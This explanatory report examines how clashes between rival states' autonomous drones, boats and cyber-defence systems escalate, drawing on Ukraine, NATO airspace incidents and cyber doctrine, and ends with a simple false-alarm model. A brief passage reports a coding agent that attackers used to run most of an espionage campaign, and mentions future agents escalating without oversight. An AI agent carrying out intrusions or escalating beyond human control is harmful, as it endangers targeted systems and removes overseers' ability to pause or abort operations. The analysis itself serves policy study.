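# Low-Level Conflict Between Autonomous Systems: How It Escalates and How It Can Be Contained

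## What low-level conflict between autonomous systems is

Low-level conflict between autonomous systems is hostile contact between rival states that involves autonomous systems on both sides and that both governments keep short of war. An autonomous system here is any machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It may be a vehicle, such as a drone or patrol boat, or a program that attacks or defends computer networks.

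Each part of the definition excludes some cases. An autonomous drone trailing a crewed warship doesn't qualify because only one side has delegated its decisions to a machine, and the ship's captain can still reconsider a response. Two drones that pilots steer at each other by radio don't qualify because people make every decision, even though nobody is aboard. Autonomous drones that two armies send against each other in open war don't qualify because neither government is trying to limit the damage.

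That last condition is the hardest to define. The threshold of war is the level of harm at which states treat an exchange as armed conflict, and the legal threshold differs from the political one. In an essay written around 2019 and published in War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, Colonel Terrie Peterkin noted that some scholars count 25 battle deaths a year as an armed conflict and more than 1,000 as a war. Destroyed machines don't add to that count, so two states could each lose a fleet of uncrewed boats without being in an armed conflict by this measure.

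The conditions also apply to actions more than to whole machines. A boat may steer around a rival on its own but need an officer's permission to ram it. An encounter between two such boats fits the definition while they only manoeuvre, but not once officers start deciding whether to ram.

The idea has no settled name, and three bodies of writing each cover only part of it. Work on the grey zone, meaning hostile action between states below the threshold of war, mostly concerns people such as coastguards, militias and hackers. Peterkin's essay is an exception, since it examines what happens when robots in the grey zone turn violent, but its cases are all hypothetical. Writing on cyber conflict comes closer. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, defines its subject as digital conflict in which AI systems sense, decide and respond to adversaries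 with no direct human intervention. But it contains little about vehicles, and it is about warfare rather than low-level conflict. The literature on autonomous weapons deals mainly with killing in war, and its central term is in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a Pentagon pushing AI into its weapons while no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

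### Two fleets and one cable

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, State A and State B, are at peace. A data cable runs along the seabed through waters that both claim. State A depends on the cable for most of its international traffic, and State B suspects that State A has fitted it with sensors that listen for submarines. Both states therefore patrol the cable, each with four uncrewed boats that carry radar, cameras, a radio jammer and a towing grapple, but no guns. Each boat has a response rule, the instructions that fix what an automated system does when it detects a given event, such as a rival boat closing on the cable or the loss of the link to shore.

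Each fleet depends on a network of shore computers, satellite links and navigation data. An automated defence with its own response rule guards the network. It can cut off a suspicious connection, restore a boat's software from a clean copy or, if its owners have allowed it, break into the computer that an attack seems to come from. One duty officer on each side watches both the boats and the network.

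The two states are thus in two contests, one on the water and one on the networks, and an incident in either can cause one in the other. Suppose one of State A's boats loses its satellite link. The cause may be a storm, a jammer on a nearby boat or an intruder on the network. The boat and the network defence may each respond to the fault under separate rules. State B then sees two hostile acts, while State A's officer knows of at most one broken link. Neither government wants a war, but the first clash can happen without an order from either.

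### Remote control, automation and autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" loosely. An explainer in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, defines autonomy simply as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. According to the same explainer, writers often rank machines by "levels of autonomy", but their levels agree so rarely that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned the concept. For most purposes, it is enough to ask who picks the action and whether a person can still stop it.

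Under remote control, a person chooses every manoeuvre and sends it over a link. Under automation, the machine follows a fixed instruction, such as keeping 200 metres from a cable. An autonomous boat has to classify the shape on its radar as a rival or a trawler, then choose whether to block it, follow it or hold back. The border between automation and autonomy is blurred, and it probably matters less for escalation than it seems to. A crude rule such as "if jammed, jam back" can start an escalation just as a sophisticated program can, because in both cases no person reviews the action before the machine takes it.

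Three terms describe the answers to the second question. A person is in the loop when the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. A person is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting but the person is watching and can cancel the action. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene, because there is no communication link or not enough time. State A's duty officer is in the loop if a boat waits for the officer's approval before towing a rival away, and on the loop if the boat starts towing and the officer has ten seconds to cancel.

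A machine can change category during an encounter, and its opponent can cause the change. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe the link to the operator as the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them crash or drift off course when it is cut. Every military therefore has a reason to build machines that keep operating without that link. In the cable case, if State B jams State A's boats to calm a confrontation, it may disconnect the one person who could have called them off.

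US policy uses a narrower test. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover command software as well as the drone or munition, because software that assigns targets to many drones makes the important decision. Their argument applies to the cable case, where a shore computer might send all four boats to the same spot even though no boat's own software decided to swarm. But both versions of the test fit low-level conflict poorly because they depend on engaging targets. A boat that sits in a rival's path may cause a crisis without engaging a target in any ordinary sense.

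### The forms it can take

Most of the acts open to the two fleets are old ones that people have long carried out themselves:

- Jamming drowns out radio signals, so that a boat loses its position fix, its video feed or its orders.
- Shadowing means following a rival closely, to watch it or to unnerve its owner.
- Blocking puts a vehicle in the rival's way, so that it must stop, turn or collide.
- Seizure means taking hold of the rival's machine and keeping it. With no crew aboard, there are no prisoners to explain.
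- Sabotage is covert damage, such as a cut cable or a fouled propeller.
- Network intrusion means entering the rival's computers without permission, to spy, to alter data or to prepare damage for later.
- Automated counter-intrusion is the reply of a defence program that traces an intruder and breaks into the intruder's computers in turn.

Of the actions listed, only automated counter-intrusion requires a machine to decide. The actions are also not listed in order of severity. Shadowing can end in a collision that sinks a boat. An intrusion may copy a few files and do no harm, but the same intrusion may blind the whole fleet a week later.

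### How a contest gets worse

Escalation is a rise in the severity or scope of a conflict, and its kinds differ by what someone chose. In deliberate escalation, someone decides to escalate, as when State B's government tires of blocking State A's boats and orders its own boats to start seizing them.

In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately, but the other side sees the act as more serious than it was meant to be. For example, State B jams the video from one of State A's boats because it does not want to be filmed, but the same frequency also carries the boat's steering commands. State A concludes that State B is trying to capture the boat and sends its other three boats.

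Accidental escalation happens when nobody chose the act. For example, State A's network defence might mistake a routine software update for an intrusion and break into a server in State B. This is a false alarm, in which a system classifies a harmless act or a fault as an attack. Wilson and Donnelly count false alarms among the risks of "self-healing" networks, which isolate and repair their own damaged parts. Such a defence may overreact to harmless events or be misled by data that an attacker has planted. Peterkin describes a similar hypothetical at sea, in which an autonomous aircraft mistakes a group of merchant ships for an enemy fleet and a swarm attacks them.

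These categories are harder to apply to autonomous systems because somebody did choose the response rule, perhaps a year earlier and with a different situation in mind. If the system follows the rule exactly in circumstances that the rule's author never imagined, the act still counts as accidental, because nobody chose that act. The victim may not accept the distinction. Autonomous systems also act quickly, so several such steps in a row could amount to a flash war, a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene.

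### How autonomous the machines are now

The best public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, so it shows what the machines can do but not how states would use them, or hold them back, while trying to avoid a war.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and that generally needed some communication with that operator. This is still roughly true of most drones, although the technology has changed quickly. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, gives the example of the Lancet, a Russian drone that loiters and then dives on its target. People at a ground station pick the target, and the operator can switch on an AI aid for the final approach. The Lancet's maker has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian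 sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person had steered it to the end.

The much cheaper Molniya, a foam and plywood craft that at first cost about $300, goes further. Once an operator locks it on to a target, an onboard camera and computer follow the moving shape and continue the attack even if the link fails. The standard version tracks contrast and motion, so it cannot tell a tank from a lorry. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against some 400 Lancets. In the kind of autonomy now in mass use, a person chooses the target and the machine completes the attack.

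Russia's V2U drone also appears to choose its own targets. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI computer, with vision software that searches for, identifies and selects targets, and they seemed to fly in groups by recognising visual markings on one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. The recovered software and the drone's behaviour in the field support this conclusion. The missing modem alone would not establish it, since a drone on a pre-programmed course needs no modem either. In the later brief with Mande, she wrote that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a machine receives a goal and works out the rest, and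 that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Both statements can be right, because picking a target is a smaller task than planning a mission.

On 6 July 2026 a drone of the Molniya family, not a V2U, killed three civilians at a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts think it was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. They had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to hold its course and the code that listed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Operators apparently chose the filling station and left the drone to find the propane tanks itself. According to The Insider's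 *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the tanks.

Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Some of it has outside support. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, but in April she had already written of civilian casualties from the V2U, so the strike may not have been the first such case.

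In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the case is new because the operators selected a category of target rather than a particular victim. Operators who ordered a patrol boat to stop "any vessel interfering with the cable" would be doing the same.

Evidence for a Ukrainian test is thinner. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats the report with the caveat "if true". The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which gives the most detail, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a mode in which they attacked whatever their recognition software found in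 a set area. Operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones went in afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* adds that no recording of the attack exists and that Kokhanovskyy was not there. The story therefore rests on one second-hand source with a commercial interest in drones.

Kokhanovskyy also explained that the test went no further because Ukraine's defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of a strike. That ban may be weakening. Meduza cites former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

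The United States is further behind in using autonomous systems than its plans suggest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found in August that American drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". A month later the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*), which is evidence that it intends to expand its use of autonomous systems.

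All of these autonomous machines are aircraft built to hit targets on the ground. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to boats that shadow and block other vessels. Open water has fewer obstacles than a city, but unlike a drone diving at a fuel tank, a boat that blocks has to predict what another moving vessel will do next.

### What is on record and what people expect

For computer networks, Wilson and Donnelly distinguish between what already exists and what is still to come. They say automated intrusion detection, defences that patch or quarantine on their own, and malware that adapts to its surroundings already exist. They expect fully autonomous attack systems, AI agents that outmanoeuvre one another, and agents that rewrite themselves and escalate without oversight in the future. They rely heavily on material from security companies, which have products to sell. Their view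 of what attackers can do also looks out of date, because AI agents have already carried out most of the steps in real intrusion campaigns.

Automated filters on networks already block automated probes constantly, but this is mild and nobody treats it as a conflict between states. No public record shows two rival states' systems escalating in response to each other, on a network or at sea. The cable case is a projection in that respect, though its parts exist separately.

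Manufacturers' announcements also count as projections. Since 2021 the Russian firm Kronshtadt has promoted a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones and give them new tasks in flight. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded it, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted could not confirm any use. Because Russia readily sends unfinished systems into combat, she takes the swarm's absence as strong evidence that it never got past the concept stage.

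The hope that autonomous systems will show restraint is also poorly tested. The theory of agreed competition holds that rivals in constant cyber contact settle on unspoken limits below armed attack. It grew out of the conduct of human operators, who can notice when a rival has held back.

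## What past clashes with uncrewed systems and in cyberspace show

No public record shows rival autonomous systems escalating against each other, so the evidence has to come from related cases involving drones that people steered or programmed before launch and cyber operations that people ran. In almost all of these cases a person chose the response, often with hours or days to decide. How far the lessons apply to autonomous systems depends on how much that person's involvement affected the outcome.

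### How often clashes grow

Nobody keeps a full register of clashes involving uncrewed systems, and governments have hidden some of them, so any estimate of how often they happen is rough. The best-documented recent run of incidents is along NATO's eastern edge. Lemieux (2026), in *Russia’s violation of NATO airspace surged 200% in 2025*, reported that violations tripled in one year. His updated count, published in Czech in EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila*, is 4 violations in 2022, 5 in 2023, 6 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 by 20 November 2026. The count includes crewed jets and missiles as well as drones.

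Other counts differ, mostly because they use different criteria. The think tank CEPA found more than 70 violations in NATO countries and Moldova since February 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 9 drone incidents in the three Baltic countries in 2025 and at least 15 in the first five months of 2026, but its count includes stray Ukrainian drones and wreckage found on the ground. The figures for Romania conflict. Its defence ministry had counted 35 drone intrusions by mid-October 2026, according to EuroZprávy.cz, while Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* reports that Romanian authorities recorded over 40 in the first half of the year. Still, the yearly figures all show incidents becoming more common.

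None of the 58 violations in Lemieux's count led NATO to attack Russian bases or crews. That is somewhat reassuring, but 58 incidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk of escalation. If every incident had the same independent chance of growing into a fight between the two sides' forces, zero fights in 58 incidents would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of about 5% per incident. At that rate, 25 incidents a year would bring a 72% chance of at least one fight. At a rate of 1%, the yearly chance would be 22%. These are not estimates of the actual risk, since real incidents come in clusters and the true rate may be far lower.

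Counting clashes also misses how shooting down drones over NATO members went from exceptional to routine within a year, even though no single clash escalated out of control. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* notes that NATO had never destroyed a Russian drone over a member state before September 2025. In 2026 allied jets shot down drones over Estonia in May, Latvia in June and August, Romania from July and Lithuania in September. The Kyiv Independent describes a restraint that is "beginning to erode".

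### Clashes that stayed low

From 1964 the United States flew Firebee reconnaissance drones over southern China, and Chinese air defences repeatedly shot them down. China claimed five by the end of April 1965 and displayed the wreckage in Beijing, where more than 30,000 people reportedly came to see it. The United States did not reply. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) uses interviews and archives to show that officials had planned this silence. If China announced a shootdown, they were to say "no comment", neither denying nor acknowledging it, and "sweat it out".

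The silence was easy to keep because there was no captured pilot to explain. It is less clear that using drones prevented a fight, because the United States also did not retaliate militarily when China shot down crewed American aircraft inside Chinese airspace. But drones did remove the need for search-and-rescue flights, which followed crewed losses and could have caused a second clash because they went close to Chinese territory or inside it.

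On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy crew lifted an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea while the ship that operated it was nearby. This seizure is the nearest precedent for the towing grapples in the cable case. The United States protested and asked for the drone back, and China returned it within a week. Nobody had died, and the dispute was simple to settle because a seized machine, unlike a sunk one, can be handed back.

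The United States and Iran came much closer to war after an Iranian missile shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace the drone had been in. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off. He said he had been told that about 150 people would die, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American press reports said that US Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part I* calls the Global Hawk probably the highest-profile case of this kind of de-escalation, but the strikes were only narrowly avoided, because Trump asked about deaths late in the process.

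In March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of them struck its propeller, and the drone's remote crew brought it down in the water. Russia denied the contact. The United States protested, released the video and kept flying. American commanders said the harassment was deliberate but were unsure about the collision, which made a mild response easier. Only the Russian pilot was at risk, and the case would have been different if he had died. Grid (2023) quoted Paul Lushenko, an army officer who studies drone warfare, as saying that there was little to compare the incident with because, until recently, states had mainly used drones in uncontested airspace.

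The largest of these incidents took place over Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 19 intrusions, according to Lendon, Yee and colleagues (2025) in *NATO shoots down Russian drones in Polish airspace*. Polish and Dutch jets shot down several of the drones, with support from Italy, Germany and other allies. Drones of this sort generally fly a route that crews load before launch, so the incident is better evidence about automation than about remote control. Poland then requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and restricted flights in the east of the country. Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland.

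NATO's restraint probably depended more on how little damage the drones did. They injured nobody, and prosecutors found no explosives in the ones they examined in the Lublin area. By shooting drones down, Poland also responded visibly without killing any Russians. NATO's restraint did not depend on believing the Russian account, since Poland's deputy prime minister argued that so many drones could not have strayed by accident.

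### Clashes that grew

On 10 February 2018, an Iranian drone took off from Syria's T-4 air base and entered Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and later said it had been armed. According to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, Israeli jets then struck the base. Syria fired missiles at the eight returning jets and brought down an F-16, whose two airmen ejected and survived. Israel then attacked twelve Syrian and Iranian targets, and Russia complained that the strikes had hampered its operations.

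CSIS's explanation is that losing the drone did not hurt Iran enough to deter another flight. This suggests that using cheap machines may not keep a conflict limited. If a rival hardly notices losing a drone, shooting it down is a weak punishment, and the victim has a reason to attack the place it came from, where there are people.

In the other case, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times with drones and rockets, starting in October 2023, and the United States answered some of the attacks with limited strikes. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Five days later American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and another strike soon afterwards killed a militia commander in Baghdad. The campaign did not extend to Iran itself, and militia attacks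 on American forces fell sharply. The drone that killed the soldiers was much like the earlier ones, so the difference in outcome seems to have come from where it landed. The case is an imperfect guide to clashes between states because the attackers were militias.

### The clashes of 2026

On 3 February 2026 an American F-35C shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea (Martinez 2026, *US fighter jet shoots down Iranian drone approaching US aircraft carrier*). Iranian boats and another drone also harassed an American-flagged merchant ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Both incidents happened during a large American build-up and amid reports of possible talks that week (TWZ, *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*).

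The shootdown caused no immediate exchange of fire, but CBS News places it only weeks before the war between the two countries. Nothing suggests that the lost drone started that war, which the build-up had made possible anyway. Still, every count of clashes that "stayed low" depends on how long analysts follow each incident. An analyst would have recorded this one as contained after a week, but might have recorded it as the first shots of a war after two months.

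On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 serving with NATO shot down what turned out to be a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that the drone was probably heading for a Russian target, and that Western officials have blamed Russian jamming for similar strays. Ukraine apologised, and experts from both countries began working on ways to prevent a repeat. If the drone had belonged to a rival, the same fault would have looked like an attack, and an apology would have been harder to offer and to believe.

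In September Italian jets shot down a drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus, before Lithuania knew whose it was. It was five kilometres from a hydroelectric plant, and the military found explosives at the site. Business Standard's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026) quotes the defence minister saying that tracing the flight path would show whether it was Russian or "a defensive drone belonging to another country". Few governments would shoot down a crewed aircraft without knowing whose it was. Former policymakers and operators whom CSIS consulted mostly agreed that a naval commander would fire more readily on an approaching drone than on a piloted aircraft. One reason is that a remote pilot may not see a warning manoeuvre, or feel threatened by it, so the defender has fewer steps to try before shooting.

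Commanders on the ground can also choose restraint. On 24 November, Polish commanders had permission to destroy a Russian drone near the Ukrainian border but held fire. They cited the risk to civilians, and the drone had already turned back east (Ion, 2026, *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO*).

### Whether deaths decide the outcome

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. He reasons that leaders send drones on missions too risky for a crew, and rivals shoot at them more freely, but losing a machine creates little demand for revenge. His war games and survey experiments support this argument.

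His best comparison is between two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across the border from Syria, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet along the same border, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. Besides the death, deniability may account for part of the difference in Russia's response, because Russia could disown a drone but could hardly disown a jet with a Russian crew.

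A death doesn't always bring retaliation. On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy agreed that if Cuba's defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would immediately strike the missile site most likely to be responsible. Four days later they shot one down, killing its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. The president's advisers made no decision to strike, and no strike took place. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked his colleagues whether to hit a missile site, the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, answered that they had "little to gain and a lot to lose".

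This case may be the most useful in the record for anyone writing a response rule. Kennedy's order of 23 October was nearly such a rule, since it called for destroying the site responsible if the defences shot down a U-2. The order seemed sensible when he approved it, but when a U-2 was shot down, the people who had to carry it out decided against it, whereas an automated system would have fired. But the "no comment" policy on drones over China was also fixed in advance, and it produced restraint every time. The effect of such a rule depends on which reply people write into it and whether anyone can still cancel it.

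Escalation also does not require a death. Israel bombed T-4 before it had lost anyone, then launched a second, larger round of strikes although both airmen had survived. In 2019 Trump approved strikes over the loss of a drone.

The explanation is better if it includes the people a reply would endanger as well as those already dead. Expected Iranian deaths stopped the American strikes in 2019, and the danger to Polish civilians was among the reasons for holding fire in November 2026. Israel's attack on T-4, by contrast, expanded a contest over one drone to include an air base and eight crewed jets, giving each side more to lose and more to avenge. In the cable case, two fleets could probably ram and seize each other's boats for some time without a crisis. The danger would grow if State A, tired of sinking cheap boats that State B replaced within a week, attacked the depot that launched them.

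Drones can still raise the total risk of escalation if they make each clash less likely to escalate but make clashes more frequent. For example, if they halve the chance that a clash escalates but triple the number of clashes, 50 percent more clashes will escalate. Lin-Greenberg's argument allows for both effects, and nobody has measured them well enough to say which is larger.

### Why cyber clashes have stayed below war

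States have had far more practice at low-level conflict in cyberspace than with uncrewed systems. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, the doctrine of contesting rivals continuously instead of waiting for an attack. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) explained why they thought this would not lead to war.

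Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that because networks connect everyone, rivals are always in contact, and because software and its weaknesses change constantly, no advantage lasts. A state that stops competing falls behind. But every state also has reasons to keep the effects of its operations below those of an armed attack. Above that level, the victim can claim self-defence and reply with conventional weapons, and a cyber war would probably be long and expensive with little lasting gain. The result is agreed competition, an idea they adapted from "agreed battle", the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's term for fights in which both sides accept limits without a formal agreement.

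Fischerkeller and Harknett also separate ordinary competition from escalation. A state can widen a campaign by breaking into more systems, or compound it by using or affecting the systems of more parties, without exceeding the agreed limits. It intensifies a campaign when it increases the frequency, duration, damage or visibility of the effects. Physical damage counts as escalation. In 2007, up to 85,000 computers flooded Estonian websites with traffic over 23 days, which was an intensification by this measure. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was an escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett point out that neither began a long spiral of escalation.

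*Cyber War Versus Cyber Realities* (2015), by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, analyses a decade of cyber disputes between rival states and finds that they usually showed restraint. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and usually limited, and their secrecy gives both governments room to back down.

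The record of cyber operations is incomplete because many victims never report intrusions, as Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledge, and governments keep their own operations secret. But a cyber exchange that grew into a war would be hard to hide, so the finding that such exchanges rarely escalate is still fairly strong, though the reasons for it are more open to dispute.

### The case that constant contact feeds on itself

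Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that the doctrine of persistent engagement had much to do with the calm in cyberspace. They write that a stable system corrects itself, as a thermostat does, and they see no such mechanism in cyberspace. Great powers have avoided attacking one another directly in every domain for decades, so the calm in cyberspace may only reflect that broader restraint. If so, it will weaken as crises multiply.

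Healey and Snyder expect retaliation to provoke more retaliation because each government regards its own operations as acceptable and its rival's as violations. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks, which was part of his reason for interfering in the 2016 US election. Americans saw the interference as unprovoked. Agencies within one government can also respond differently to the same intrusion. The US military might hold back because it considers the intrusion normal espionage, while the Justice Department indicts the people responsible. Healey and Snyder add that rivals have few channels for warning each other that a tit-for-tat exchange is going too far.

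Fischerkeller and Harknett had themselves said that a state that keeps losing ground might see no way out except an attack with physical effects. They thought persistent engagement would prevent this by stopping any lasting imbalance. Healey and Snyder object that governments now say openly that they want to dominate cyberspace, and that a state that wins such a contest pushes its rival towards a physical attack.

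Healey and Snyder's strongest evidence is that, after eight years, they can find no obvious fall in hostile operations. That counts against the promise that persistent engagement would make cyberspace more stable, but it doesn't show a spiral towards war, and they don't identify one. Both they and Fischerkeller and Harknett are explaining why a long run of clashes stayed below armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett attribute this to incentives that should last, while Healey and Snyder attribute it to political conditions that may not.

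### Whether the record carries over to autonomous agents

Autonomous cyber agents, AI systems that plan and run operations with little or no human direction, were theoretical when Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding agent for espionage against about thirty targets around the world. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) describes the operation as the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and carried out. The attackers automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

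The campaign fits agreed competition quite well. It was spying, which states have long tolerated from one another up to a point, and people still chose the targets and supervised the operation. It shows that a state can automate most of an intrusion, but it provides almost no evidence of how an exchange would go if a defender's agent hit back.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Kraprayoon and six co-authors for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines future systems that could run whole campaigns alone at the level of the best criminal and state hackers. To qualify, an agent must be able to carry out an operation that would now require tens of experienced hackers, several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. According to the March 2026 Just Security article, which draws on the report, such agents might be technically feasible before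 the end of the decade. Progress since then suggests they may be feasible sooner.

The article's most important point for escalation is that a shortage of skilled operators has limited how many cyber campaigns a state can run and how long it can keep them going. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyber operations became cruder within weeks as it used up the tools and access it had prepared. Agents would loosen that limit, since many copies could work through a whole sector at once.

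If that is right, some of the restraint in past cyber conflict was not deliberate. A government that lacked the staff to answer every intrusion had to let most of them pass, and its rivals may have mistaken this for tolerance. With enough agents, that government could answer every intrusion. According to the article, human control also helped keep past operations calibrated, because someone could pause, redirect or abort them. It describes agents as unlikely to change states' reasons for caution, but likely to bring more frequent attacks on military systems, by tools whose failures people understand less well, and to leave less time to clear up a misunderstanding.

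The same problem affects agreed competition. Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend operations whose effects a government can reverse, or increase and reduce as the rival reacts. An agent might do this well if its owner has specified what to watch for. But an agent that counts intrusions without analyzing why a rival has held back could miss the unspoken limits.

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more hopeful. He argues that AI works where representative data is plentiful and people agree on what they want. Both conditions depend on institutions, meaning shared rules, standards and routines. War destroys these conditions because it is rare, surprising and full of deception. Grey-zone conflict partly preserves them, since rivals there struggle inside systems they share. AI should therefore suit low-level contests better than battle.

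The cable patrols would meet Lindsay's conditions unusually well. The boats would meet in the same waters every day, record thousands of encounters and follow simple instructions about distance. His scepticism about AI in war looks weaker now that Russia appears to have fielded the V2U, a drone that picks its own targets, but his broader point about judgement still holds.

The argument is only partly reassuring about escalation, because Lindsay also expects adversaries to corrupt the data an AI system relies on and to move a conflict into situations it was not trained for. A patrol boat's software might handle a thousand ordinary encounters correctly and then meet its first attempted seizure, at night, with the satellite link down. Its training data would hold few examples of this kind of encounter, which is the most likely to start a crisis.

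## Predicting how two automated response rules will act on each other

Engineers write a response rule before the boats leave harbour, so its owner can estimate much of what will follow by hand. Separate calculations are needed for the danger that an exchange can start by mistake and never stop, and for the danger that each reply can be harsher than the act it answers. These calculations are theoretical and assume conditions much simpler than those of a real patrol.

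### False alarms under reply in kind

Suppose one boat from State A and one from State B are beside the cable. In each round, a boat either attacks the other, say by jamming it, or holds back. Both follow the same response rule: a boat attacks if its rival seemed to attack in the last round, and otherwise holds back. Their sensors never miss a real attack, but in a quiet round they report one by mistake with probability e. The designers can also make the rule more generous by having a boat ignore an apparent attack with probability g.

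Let x be the chance that a boat attacks in a given round. A boat perceives an attack either because the rival made one, which has probability x, or because the rival held back and the sensors got it wrong, which has probability e(1 − x). It then replies with probability 1 − g. So the chance of an attack in the next round, x', is:

x' = (1 − g)(x + e(1 − x))

Without generosity, g is 0 and the equation becomes x' = x + e(1 − x), so x can only rise towards 100%. If e is 0.001 and a round lasts one second, the boats will on average be attacking in half of all rounds within twelve minutes and in 90% after 38 minutes.

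This happens because the rule has no way to end an exchange. The first false alarm on either side comes after about 500 rounds on average, or a little over eight minutes. If State A's boat has the false alarm, it jams State B's boat, State B's boat jams back, and State A's boat responds in turn. The boats keep alternating, each attacking every second round, until another false alarm about 17 minutes later, on average, fills the quiet rounds. From then on, both boats jam continuously.

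Better sensors only delay this. Two boats would average a year before the first false alarm only if each was wrong once in about 63 million checks. With more boats it comes sooner, after about two minutes if all eight are on patrol with the original error rate.

A little generosity changes the result completely. Setting x' equal to x gives the level at which attacks settle:

x = (1 − g)e / (g + e − ge)

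With e at 0.001 and g at 0.1, this is 0.0009 divided by 0.1009, or about 0.9%. False alarms are as common as before, but each apparent attack now has a one in ten chance of going unanswered. A mistaken exchange therefore lasts ten attacks on average, and fewer than one in a hundred lasts more than 44.

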